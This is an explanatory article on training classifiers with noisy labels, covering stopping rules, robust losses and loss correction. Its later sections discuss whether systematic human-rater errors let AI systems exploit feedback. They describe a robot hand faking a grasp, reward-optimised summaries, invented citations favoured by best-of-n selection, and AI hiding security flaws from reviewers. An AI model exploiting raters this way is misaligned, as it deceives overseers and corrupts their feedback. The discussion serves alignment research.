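The early-stopping theorem shows that a good stopping point exists under its assumptions, but not how to find it on real data. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on MNIST. They used half of the test set for the rules that need validation images and the other half to measure how much accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best epoch.

- The training-loss plateau rule stops when the loss on the noisy training labels has fallen by less than 1% over five epochs.
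- The complexity rule stops when the average "statistical complexity" of the predictions peaks. This quantity is zero when a prediction gives every class the same probability and when it is completely certain. With ten classes, it is highest when the top class has a probability of about 0.76.
- Noisy validation picks the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out images whose labels have the same kind of noise as the training labels.
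- Label Wave tracks the share of training images whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, and stops at the first minimum.

The table shows the percentage points of clean test accuracy that each rule lost, averaged over ten runs.

| Stopping rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch (200) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training-loss plateau | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
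| Complexity peak | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, three-epoch average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Stopping only when the training loss levels off is almost as bad as not stopping early, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises wrong labels.

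The complexity rule works up to ρ = 0.4 and then fails badly. Complexity peaked when the network's average confidence was about 0.6 to 0.7. At ρ = 0.8, a network that has learned only the true classes gives its top choice a probability of about 0.2, so it can reach a confidence of 0.6 only by memorising. Complexity peaked at epoch 32 on average, while the best epoch was around 3.

Label Wave needs neither clean labels nor held-out images. Early in training, fewer predictions change each epoch as the network settles on the true classes. The number of changes rises again when the network starts switching mislabelled images to their wrong labels. Of the nine versions Baygorrea and Gomes tried, the one without smoothing did best, but they used clean labels to rank the versions, so its results may be slightly inflated.

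Noisy validation and Label Wave also worked with other optimiser settings and on Fashion-MNIST. Under uniform noise, their average losses were 0.3 to 1.2 points, compared with 19 to 26 points for the complexity rule. All these runs used the same small architecture.

### Why noisy validation labels can pick the best epoch

Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong in both the training set and a validation set of 1,000 images. At its best epoch, the MNIST network classifies about 965 of the validation images correctly. About 60% of those images have the correct label, so the network's prediction matches the label on about 579 of them. About 2 of its 35 errors also match a wrong label by chance, which brings the total number of matches to about 581.

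After 200 epochs, the network classifies only 659 images correctly. About 395 of those classifications match the images' labels, and the 341 errors add about 15 chance matches, for a total of 410. Validation accuracy has dropped from 58% to 41%, so the earlier epoch is clearly the better choice. Training accuracy rises over the same period because the network memorises the training labels. It can't memorise the validation labels because it isn't trained on them.

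A validation accuracy of 58% looks poor but is close to the 60% maximum, and only the comparison between epochs matters.

The method becomes less precise near the noise threshold. At ρ = 0.8, a three-point difference in clean accuracy changes the expected number of matches on 500 images by less than two, and chance can easily reverse such a small difference. This explains why, at ρ = 0.8, the method lost 3.8 points with 500 images but only 0.8 with 5,000.

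Ma, Hou and colleagues (*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, 2025) found that noisy validation also works for larger images. They trained networks on PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images of tissue in nine classes. With 50% uniform noise and ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 93.8% at the best epoch, 93.0% at the epoch chosen by noisy validation, and 52.3% over the last few epochs. Noisy validation did worse at 20% noise, where the chosen epoch was 3.1 points less accurate than the best one and results varied more between runs.

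Holding out validation images also leaves fewer for training, though the MNIST comparison avoided this by taking its validation images from the test set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), which introduced Label Wave, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise that depended on the image. Accuracy was 78.0% with a tenth of the data held out, 77.4% with a fifth held out, and 80.5% with Label Wave, which used all the data for training. The best possible epoch gave 80.9%. After using noisy validation to choose the number of epochs, retraining on all the data for that many epochs could recover some of the lost accuracy.

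Other settings can be chosen the same way. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), for example, uses learning rates found by a search on a noisy 10% of the training set.

### Batch size and learning rate

Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce the random fluctuations in the weight updates. Rolnick and colleagues tested batches of 32 to 256 images on diluted MNIST and found that larger batches reduced the damage from label noise. They also trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates. The best rate was 1 on clean data and fell as the noise increased. With noisy labels, training at a rate of 1 became unstable.

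They attribute both results to noise reducing the effective batch size. The gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, leaving a small signal from the correct labels. A batch of 128 contains about 12 deliberately correct labels at α = 10, but about one at α = 100.

By a rough estimate from the voting calculation, the batch would have to be about 65 times as large, or more than 8,000 images instead of 128, for the correct label's lead to stand out as clearly at α = 100 as at α = 10. Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect to enlarging the batch, without using more memory. Ten steps at a tenth of the rate move the weights about as far as one step at the full rate, and their random errors partly cancel, as they would in a batch ten times as large.

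Neither change prevents memorisation. Liu and Lu used the whole training set in every update, and their arithmetic networks still fitted all the wrong answers. Larger batches are therefore most useful when data are plentiful and very noisy. With a fixed set of labels, training still has to stop early.

### Loss functions that tolerate uniform noise

Another option is to replace cross-entropy with one of Ghosh and colleagues' symmetric losses, whose values for the K possible labels always add up to the same constant C. To see why these tolerate uniform noise, let L be the loss for the true class. The losses for the other classes then add up to C − L, so the expected loss is

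(1 − ρ)L + (C − L)ρ/(K − 1) = εL + Cρ/(K − 1).

Only L depends on the classifier, so below the noise threshold the same classifier minimises the expected loss with and without noise, even if the model is too limited to output the softened probabilities.

Mean absolute error is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. If the label's predicted probability is q, the loss is 2 − 2q, so the losses for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2, whatever the network predicts.

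Training with mean absolute error is slow because the gradient almost vanishes when q, the probability the network gives the assigned label, is low. Cross-entropy pushes that label's score up by 1 − q, and mean absolute error pushes it up by 2q(1 − q). When q is 0.001, the pushes are 0.999 and 0.002. This helps with wrong labels, since a network that has learned the true classes gives them a low probability, and they then have little effect on training. But difficult images with correct labels also have little effect. With 1,000 classes, q starts at about 0.001 for every image, so training may hardly get started.

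Ghosh and colleagues compared cross-entropy, squared error and mean absolute error on six datasets. The table gives test accuracy on four of them, two of images and two of news articles.

| Dataset | Labels wrong | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 60% | 58.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
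| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| RCV1 (50 topics) | 0% | 91.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| RCV1 (50 topics) | 60% | 79.1% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Reuters newswire (46 topics) | 0% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| Reuters newswire (46 topics) | 60% | 46.7% | 40.8% | 63.6% |

Mean absolute error did much better than cross-entropy under heavy noise, but scored four points lower on clean RCV1 data. Squared error isn't symmetric, but its sum over the labels stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2, which may be why it also did well on three of these datasets.

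The proof applies to the expected loss over unlimited data. On a fixed training set, a network that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, reaches the minimum mean absolute error of zero. In practice, the protection against wrong labels must therefore come partly from the weak gradients, which slow memorisation.

Newer losses are designed to keep this tolerance without the slow training. On CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise, training with the loss from *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) gave 83.2% accuracy at the last epoch, compared with 80.4% for the best competing loss.

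### Correcting the loss with a few trusted labels

Loss correction keeps cross-entropy but adjusts the network's output to account for the noise. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gave two such corrections for deep networks, both based on a matrix of the probabilities that the noise turns one class into another. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimated this matrix from a small set of examples with trusted labels:

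1. Train a network on the noisy labels.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each class and average its predicted probabilities. The average for class 3 estimates how often the noise gives a 3 each possible label.
3. Train a second network. For noisy examples, use the matrix to convert its predictions for the true class into predictions for the noisy label before computing the loss. For trusted examples, use the ordinary loss.

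With uniform noise at ρ = 0.4, the correction turns complete confidence in class 3 into a probability of 0.6 for the label 3 and 0.044 for each other label. The network can therefore be confident about the true class without a penalty. But it can still reduce the loss by memorising wrong labels. If it switches its prediction for a mislabelled image from the true class to the assigned one, the loss on that image falls from 3.1 to 0.5.

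Hendrycks and colleagues tested the correction method on CIFAR-10 at 11 noise levels, from clean labels to completely random ones, with a tenth of the training labels trusted. The average test error across noise levels was 31.9% with plain training and 6.9% with the correction method. A network trained on only the trusted examples had an error of 31.3%.

Under uniform noise, much of this gain may not require trusted labels. The 2016 method, which estimates the matrix from the noisy data alone, had an average error of 8.6% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, its error was slightly higher than that of plain training (13.9% against 12.3%), while the trusted-label method reduced the error to 6.3%.

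### How much special methods add today

Recent benchmarks suggest that under uniform noise, special methods improve little on plain training that stops at a good epoch. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) compared methods that use 5,000 CIFAR images with clean labels and 45,000 with noisy labels. The paper's own method trains a small network on the clean images to correct noisy labels, then updates the corrections every five epochs as the main classifier improves. FasTEN, a newer method related to loss correction, re-estimates the noise matrix throughout training.

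The table gives test accuracy at the best and last epochs for a 34-layer residual network.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Plain training, best / last | FasTEN, best / last | Lin and colleagues, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 91.1% / 82.8% | 91.5% / 86.2% | 92.5% / 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 87.9% / 71.3% | 88.4% / 77.6% | 89.3% / 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 82.5% / 59.9% | 82.9% / 70.0% | 85.5% / 84.6% |
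| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 49.9% / 26.8% | 50.4% / 26.1% | 50.9% / 50.7% |

Lin and colleagues' method beat plain training by 9 to 25 points at the last epoch, but by only 1 to 3 points at the best epoch. Choosing the best epoch here required test labels, but anyone with 5,000 clean images could use some of them to choose it nearly as well. At 60% noise, plain training's best result was 82.5%, close to the 83.2% reached with the 2025 loss, although the two studies may have used different networks and definitions of noise.

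Ma and colleagues tested ten special methods on PathMNIST and chose the epoch using noisy validation labels, as someone without clean labels would have to. At 50% uniform noise, only two of the methods beat plain training, which scored 93.0%, and the better one reached 95.0%. The gain was larger at 20% noise, where a method that estimates the noise matrix scored 96.0% and plain training scored 91.3%. Each setting had only three runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

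At a nominal 90% noise, no method exceeded 25% accuracy, even at its best epoch. This is unsurprising if 90% of the labels were actually wrong, because the threshold for nine classes is 88.9%. It is unclear from the description of the noise whether a redrawn label could be correct by chance.

These methods are more useful when nobody can monitor training, because several of them maintain their accuracy through the last epoch. They also help more when wrong labels depend on the image.

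### Wrong labels that change at every step

DisturbLabel reduced overfitting by redrawing some labels at every step, which leaves no fixed wrong label to memorise. A result from October 2025 shows that such fresh noise can determine whether training succeeds.

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-class problem in which every given label is correct. Each input has one patch with a weak signal that indicates the class and another with strong random noise. A network can fit the training labels by memorising the noise patches, but this does not help it classify new inputs.

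They proved that when the signal is weak enough, ordinary gradient descent makes the training loss as small as desired, but the test error stays at 24% or more. If each label instead flips with a small probability, independently at every step, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in a patch, and C is a positive constant.

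The flips limit how confident the network can become about any one training example. Once the network is confident, training on a correct label hardly changes its output, while training on a flipped one sharply reduces its confidence. At p = 0.1, the two effects balance on average when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The flips therefore stop the memorised noise from growing. The network continues to learn the signal because it is common to all the examples, so the effects of the flips largely average out across them at each step.

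In an experiment by Huang and colleagues with 200 examples and 2,000 values per patch, ordinary training reached almost zero loss but had poor test accuracy. With 10% fresh flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. Fresh flips also helped a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and the benefit grew with the amount of noise. The proof covers only a two-layer network with a particular activation function, and requires d to be at least on the order of n².

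Flipping labels at random again at each training step doesn't correct labels that are already wrong. With two classes and a flip probability of p = 0.1, a mislabelled image still has its wrong label in 90% of steps, so on average the network still learns the wrong answer for it. Making the original errors vary would require new labels from other people, which costs money.

### Buying many noisy labels or fewer clean ones

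Rolnick and colleagues left open how to balance the cost of accurate labels against the cost of more data. As a first answer, the 1/ε² rule implies that a noisy label is worth about ε² as much as a clean one, so noisy labels are the better purchase when they cost less than that fraction of the clean price.

Suppose a project has ten classes, plenty of free images and $6,000 for labels. Experts charge $1 per label and are always right. Crowd workers charge 20 cents and make uniformly random errors. The money buys 6,000 expert labels or 30,000 crowd labels.

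| Crowd labels wrong (ρ) | Margin (ε) | Worth of one crowd label (ε²) | 30,000 crowd labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.778 | 0.605 | 18,100 clean labels |
| 0.4 | 0.556 | 0.309 | 9,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.198 | 5,900 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 3,300 |
| 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.012 | 370 |

Crowd labels are the better choice up to an error rate of about 50%. But if each image also costs 30 cents to collect, the budget pays for about 4,600 images with expert labels or 12,000 with crowd labels. At ρ = 0.4, the 12,000 crowd labels are only about as useful as 3,700 clean ones, so expert labels are the better choice.

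The rule may overstate the value of noisy labels. In Khan and Misri's text experiments, a dataset with 40% of its labels replaced was as useful as a clean dataset about 15% of its size. At that rate, the 30,000 crowd labels would be as useful as 4,500 clean ones, fewer than the 6,000 from experts. Most of their tasks had fewer than ten options, which explains part of the difference. The rule also depends on the errors averaging out during training, which doesn't happen if the network trains until it has memorised the crowd labels.

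If ρ is known, the formula for noisy accuracy can convert a score on noisy test labels into an estimate of clean accuracy, but the conversion magnifies the random error. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, the estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points with 1,000 expert labels and 2.8 points with 1,000 crowd labels at ρ = 0.4. Matching the experts' precision would take about nine times as many crowd labels and cost nearly twice as much. The project in this example, where images are free, should therefore consider crowd labels for training and for choosing the epoch, but pay experts to label the final test set.

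## Labelling errors that follow a pattern, and the argument about human feedback

Uniform noise spreads wrong labels evenly, so no single wrong class gets many of them. People's mistakes are less even. Someone labelling handwritten digits will confuse a 4 with a 9 far more often than with a 0, and mostly when the writing is sloppy. Errors like these can outnumber the correct labels at much lower noise levels than uniform errors can.

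Suppose that a share c of all the errors goes to one particular wrong class. The correct label then has probability 1 − ρ and its main rival has probability cρ, so the correct label stays ahead only while

ρ < 1/(1 + c).

With ten classes and uniform errors, c is 1/9 and the limit is 0.9. If half the errors go to one class, the limit falls to 0.67. If all of them do, it falls to 0.5, regardless of the number of classes. Oyen and colleagues also conclude that the limit can be as low as 0.5 when the noise depends on the true class.

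### Errors that favour some wrong classes

Rolnick and colleagues tested this kind of structured noise by training four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST with α = 20. They varied δ, which sets how strongly the noise favours some wrong classes. The noise is uniform at δ = 0. At δ = 1, the most common wrong label is as common as the correct one, and the other wrong labels become less common in equal steps.

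The table applies this to 210 labels on images of the digit 3, of which 10 are deliberately correct and 200 are noisy. The last column repeats the earlier voting calculation, assuming that the full dataset of 1.26 million labels is split between about 150 groups of similar images, or 8,400 labels per vote.

| δ | Correct labels | Most common wrong label | Chance that this wrong label wins the vote |
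|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 25 | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 27 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 28 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 29 | 21% |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The experiment gave much the same picture. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1, then dropped sharply.

Rolnick and colleagues found that it made little difference which wrong classes the noise favoured. They first trained the network repeatedly on a small part of MNIST to find which digits it confused. They then biased the noise towards the most confusable digits, the least confusable ones, or digits ranked at random. Noise based on the random ranking did slightly more harm than noise that favoured the most confusable digits. They suggest this may help explain why networks often do well on real noisy datasets, where errors tend to fall on related classes.

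Real datasets also contain images that belong to none of the classes. Rolnick and colleagues found that randomly labelled images from another dataset did less harm than mislabelled images from the original dataset. They added that such images might raise accuracy if their labels reflect a real resemblance, as when someone labels a wolf "dog".

In all these tests, the noise depended at most on an image's true class, so a neat 4 was as likely to be labelled 9 as a sloppy 4 was.

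### Errors near a decision boundary

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B above. If 5% of the labels flip at random, the best boundary is still 0.5, and a classifier trained on unlimited data loses no accuracy. If the same number of wrong labels all fall on inputs between 0.5 and 0.55 instead, every label there is A. The best fit to the labels then moves the boundary to 0.55, and the classifier gets 5% of new inputs wrong.

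About the same number of errors can do twice as much damage. Flipping slightly more than half of the labels between 0.5 and 0.6 moves the boundary to 0.6, so the classifier gets 10% of new inputs wrong. With more data labelled this way, it would only learn the wrong boundary more precisely.

If every input has one clear true class, twice the corruption rate ρ is also the most accuracy an ideal classifier can lose. It can err only on inputs where a wrong label is at least as common as the correct one. At least half of the labels on those inputs are wrong, so they can make up at most 2ρ of all inputs.

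Oyen and colleagues modelled label noise as a distribution over the input space and found that accuracy depends on the shape of that distribution as well as the amount of noise. When the noise was concentrated near decision boundaries, accuracy could fall even at low noise levels. Recent methods designed for noisy labels also lost accuracy when the noise depended on the input.

Learning theorists have long separated these cases. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) divides noise models into benign ones, which affect all examples in the same way, and adversarial ones. Angluin and Laird's random flips are benign. An adversary who can insert examples needs far fewer wrong labels to do harm than random flipping does. An adversary who controls 10% of the training set can add one wrong label for every correct label on a kind of input that makes up 11% of the genuine data.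 No learner can tell from the labels which answer is right for those inputs. Random flips at the same rate would do no lasting damage. If human annotators all misjudge the same kind of input, their labels for it are just as misleading as an adversary's.

Zhu and colleagues proved that training as if there were no noise is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method can guarantee a substantially lower error in the worst case. Their result covers noise that can vary from input to input. They measured this noise by "relative signal strength", the ratio of the leading class's advantage in the noisy labels to its advantage in the clean ones. Under uniform noise, this ratio equals the label margin ε.

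That guarantee is relative to what other methods can achieve. Where a wrong label is more common than the correct one, the signal strength is zero, and ignoring the noise is optimal only because every other method fails too. A method with extra information, such as a set of trusted labels, could do better.

### Mistakes that people make

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found that human errors are also harder to detect than synthetic ones. They developed a way to add human-made mistakes to two crowdsourced language datasets, SNLI and TweetNLP, and these mistakes resembled real label errors that people had verified by hand. To find wrong labels, they ranked held-out examples by the loss of a fine-tuned language model, starting with the labels to which the model gave the lowest probability. This simple ranking clearly outperformed more complicated detection methods from earlier work.

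An example suggests why. SNLI labels record whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose a model gives a tricky pair a probability of 0.55 for "neutral", which is correct, 0.40 for "follows" and 0.05 for "contradicts". A careless annotator would probably choose "follows", which has a loss of 0.92, compared with 0.60 for the correct label, so the mistake hardly stands out. With uniform noise, the wrong label would be "contradicts" half the time, and its loss of 3.0 would put the example near the top of a list ranked by loss.

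Chong and colleagues recommend human-made noise as a better test of robustness. But it isn't worse than uniform noise in every respect. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, networks trained on human errors resisted adversarial attacks better than those trained on the same amount of uniform noise.

### Human ratings as noisy labels

Many AI assistants learn partly from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When the raters are mistaken, the reward model trains on wrong labels.

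Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) brings the MNIST results into this discussion. It is a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, between the optimistic Simplicia and Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Simplicia's argument runs as follows:

1. A network trained on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every correct one still does well, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one.
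2. Human ratings are labels too, and some of them are wrong.
3. If future AI systems respond to wrong labels as the MNIST network did, biased ratings should make them a little worse, not deadly.

Simplicia raises this as a question and accepts that the MNIST result might not carry over. She adds that the opposing thought experiments also rest on assumptions that might not hold.

The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who went on to write more of Doomimir's part in the comments, pointed to an item in Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. According to that item, human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The reply has four steps:

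1. Raters' mistakes are systematic, so many raters make the same mistake on the same kind of question.
2. For some questions, the answer that raters most often prefer is therefore wrong.
3. Training rewards a model for predicting the ratings, including the mistaken ones.
4. A more capable model predicts these mistakes better, and a system that seeks high ratings will exploit them.

Both sides can accept the majority argument. They disagree about how often the second step is true, how serious those cases are, and how readily real training methods lead a model to learn the mistakes. The MNIST experiments can't show how often raters agree on a wrong answer, because Rolnick and colleagues chose the noise themselves and never made a wrong label more likely than the correct one.

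Another commenter objected that the MNIST noise was random, which is the easiest kind to remove. A further comment illustrated the difference with two decks of cards, one that should contain only 0s and one that should contain only 1s. Suppose a third of the cards in each deck are wrong. If they are in random positions, the best prediction for the first deck is always 0, which is right for every card in the original deck. If every third card is wrong, a good predictor learns the sequence 0, 0, 1 and gets a third of the original cards wrong. (The commenter's own sequence has two wrong cards in every three, so it changes the error rate as well as the pattern.)

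The same comment gives a more practical case. Suppose people reward an AI when they find no security flaws in its code. Once the AI can write flaws that they never notice, their ratings no longer distinguish safe code from code with hidden flaws, even if they check every program twice.

### What the MNIST results can support

Davis first wrote that there were twenty "wrong" labels for every correct one. A reader pointed out that this is impossible. With ten classes, each example has only nine possible wrong labels, so if none is more common than the correct one, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones by at most nine to one. Davis traced the mistake to a misread figure and changed "wrong" to "noisy", since some noisy labels are correct by chance. In the example with 210 labels, 30 are correct and 180 are wrong, a ratio of six to one.

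Wentworth and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had a longer exchange about the structured noise. Turner quoted Rolnick and colleagues' statement that their result holds "even when erroneous labels are biased towards confusing classes". Wentworth replied that the correct label had remained the most probable in those tests. When the leading wrong label became equally probable, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, by Wentworth's reading of the chart, which is roughly what a tie should produce. If the wrong label became more common than the correct one, the network would presumably learn the wrong label.

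Turner answered that mislabelling a digit often, but less than half the time, is also a simple and predictable error. If predictable errors were so harmful, accuracy should have fallen well before wrong labels became as common as correct ones.

Wentworth's explanation was that accuracy depends only on which label the network rates most probable. Suppose 20% of the 1s have the label 7. A well-trained network should give each 1 about a 20% probability of being a 7, so 1 will still be the most probable label. Accuracy should stay flat until the two labels are equally common, fall to about 50% at that point and drop to nearly zero beyond it. If the network instead chose labels at random according to its probabilities, it would label about a fifth of the 1s as 7s.

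This distinction matters for language models because they often generate text by sampling from their probabilities. If a minority of the training examples share a mistake, it can then appear in some of the output, even though the correct answer is more probable.

A commenter in the thread challenged the prediction that accuracy would stay flat. On ImageNet, accuracy declined as noise increased, even though the correct label was always the most common. Someone suggested that the network had too little data to average out the noise, and asked whether adding noise had also reduced the number of clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues had kept that number fixed. A shortage of data is still the likely explanation, because the number of labels a network needs grows faster than the dilution ratio.

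Accuracy also stays flat as label noise rises only if training stops before the network fits individual labels, or if a design like dilution makes fitting them impossible. Nakkiran and Bansal's networks mislabelled about 30% of new cats, the same share as were mislabelled in the training data. This result supports Wentworth's general concern more than the MNIST chart does, though it comes from image classifiers trained until they fully fitted their labels. It also weakens Turner's point that errors do little harm when most labels are correct.

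Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment, in which every training label was wrong, shows what happens when the correct label is less common than a wrong one. When no 3 in the training data was labelled 3, the network almost never classified a new 3 correctly. The errors did not have to be complicated for the network to learn them.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Turner also cited OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers fine-tuned large pretrained models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The smaller models' mistakes aren't random because they reflect what those models failed to learn. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can check the labels easily, unlike human ratings of advanced AI.

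EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the usual measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, and "ceiling" is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. A student scores 0 if it copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Many students score in between.

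EleutherAI points out that the student can succeed only if it is not too good at predicting the teacher's labels. This problem differs from memorising individual wrong labels, because the student is scored on new examples. A student that learns the rule behind the teacher's mistakes can reach a PGR of 0 without memorising anything.

Turner's argument was that larger students kept improving even though the teacher stayed the same size. Wentworth read approximate figures from the charts for language tasks and came to a different conclusion:

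| | Share of cases | Student agrees with teacher | Student's errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Teacher is wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| All cases | 100% | 82% | 34% |

On these figures, the student is right 66% of the time, six percentage points more than its teacher. Wentworth attributed 28 of the student's 34 points of error to imitating the teacher, and concluded that imitation was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

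Another commenter objected that this counts too much as imitation, because the large model might have got some hard questions wrong even after training on correct labels. For example, if it would have failed on half of the teacher's mistakes anyway, those failures would account for 20 of the 28 points and imitation for only 8. Measuring this requires results from the same large model trained on correct labels, which the charts Wentworth used didn't show. In those charts, the student made fewer errors, and its errors were less like the teacher's, as the difference in computing power between the two models grew.

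The same commenter thought another result in OpenAI's paper was the best reason for doubt. The large model copied many of the teacher's mistakes when they were easy to predict. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, where the outcome depends on whether the errors form a group that the network can recognise.

*Weak to strong generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the theory behind this. A student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. A strong enough student should eventually be able to fit those mistakes, at which point the advantage disappears. Greater capacity therefore helps the student learn both the task and the teacher's mistakes.

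Early stopping might help, as it does with random noise. One commenter expected that careful stopping could usually keep accuracy from falling as students get larger, at least with a fixed teacher and a model that isn't deliberately performing badly. Accuracy would level off instead, because larger students would have to stop very early. This depends on the student learning the task faster than it learns the mistakes.

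Choosing when to stop training is harder than under uniform noise. Suppose a teacher is always wrong on a recognisable 20% of questions and always right on the rest. On held-out questions, a student that answers everything correctly matches 80% of the teacher's labels, while one that has learned the teacher's mistakes matches 100%. Validation accuracy measured with this teacher's labels would therefore be higher for the worse student, whereas with randomly wrong labels it would still be higher for the better one. Choosing the stopping point therefore requires validation labels that don't share the teacher's mistakes.

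### From wrong ratings to wrong rewards

The majority argument also applies to comparisons between two answers. As long as fewer than half of the recorded preferences flip at random, the answer that careful raters would prefer wins most of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on enough comparisons can still rank the answers correctly.

Two groups of raters can each be right 80% of the time but make different kinds of errors. In one group, every rater has an independent 20% chance of error on every comparison. In the other, all the raters are wrong about the same fifth of the comparisons, perhaps because they favour answers with impressive but invented citations. A majority vote among five raters reduces the error rate to 5.8% in the first group but leaves it at 20% in the second. Adding more raters reduces the error rate further only in the first group.

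Training an assistant on the reward model can make the second kind of error much more common. Suppose one in ten of an assistant's draft answers contains invented citations, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. If a system writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, its final answer will contain invented citations whenever at least one draft does, which happens 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A classifier has no comparable step, because it doesn't choose which images it will see.

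In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand using human judgements of video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, used this result to argue that models already learn to exploit raters' mistakes.

Davis, writing as Simplicia, replied that the robot had learned everything from rewards, whereas language models get most of their abilities from predicting text. Developers then adjust them with human feedback and usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In a 2020 experiment on summarising text, weakening this penalty always raised the reward model's score, but human raters' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question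 marks and the phrase "pls halp".

Davis took the experiment as evidence that the penalty works and that researchers can study these failures safely. Wentworth pointed out that people had also judged the final summaries, so the experiment could show where the reward model differed from human raters but not where the raters were wrong. Raters might be wrong about a widely believed falsehood, a citation that nobody checks, or advice whose drawbacks appear only years later.

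A penalty strong enough to prevent very rare behaviour can still allow a common flaw to spread. The penalty usually measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the new model often gives answers that were improbable under the original. If a type of answer originally had probability b, making it certain requires a divergence of at least −ln b. That is 2.3 nats for a flaw that appeared in one answer in ten, and 13.8 nats for one that appeared in one in a million.

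This partly supports both positions. Davis argued that threats or bribes aimed at raters would require a large divergence, which is true if the original model almost never produces them. Someone pointed out in reply that internet text contains plenty of reasoning about threats and promises, so they may not be that rare. Wentworth was mainly concerned about less obvious tricks that work better on raters, and the penalty is weakest against flawed answers that already look like ordinary good ones.

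### How many errors are tolerable

Even if ratings contained only random errors, the accuracy in the MNIST experiments might be too low for a powerful AI. As one commenter on Davis's post observed, an AI that people use very many times needs to be far more reliable than 90%. If each decision has an independent 10% chance of a serious error, the chance of getting through 44 decisions without one is about 1%. Even if the chance of error per decision is 0.01%, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one is only 37%.

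Another commenter doubted that the errors would be independent, because a system that reflects on its own goals and beliefs might notice that one decision is unlike its usual ones and look for a mistake. The commenter thought what mattered was how large an error there could be in the goals that such a system settles on, and had never seen a convincing estimate.

Reflection of this kind would help most with isolated errors. A systematic error in the ratings would also affect the system's usual decisions, so a decision based on it might not look unusual. Test accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because it gives every mistake the same weight. If two models are both 99% accurate, but one makes its mistakes on trivial questions and the other makes them whenever its raters are easy to deceive, the second could be much more dangerous.
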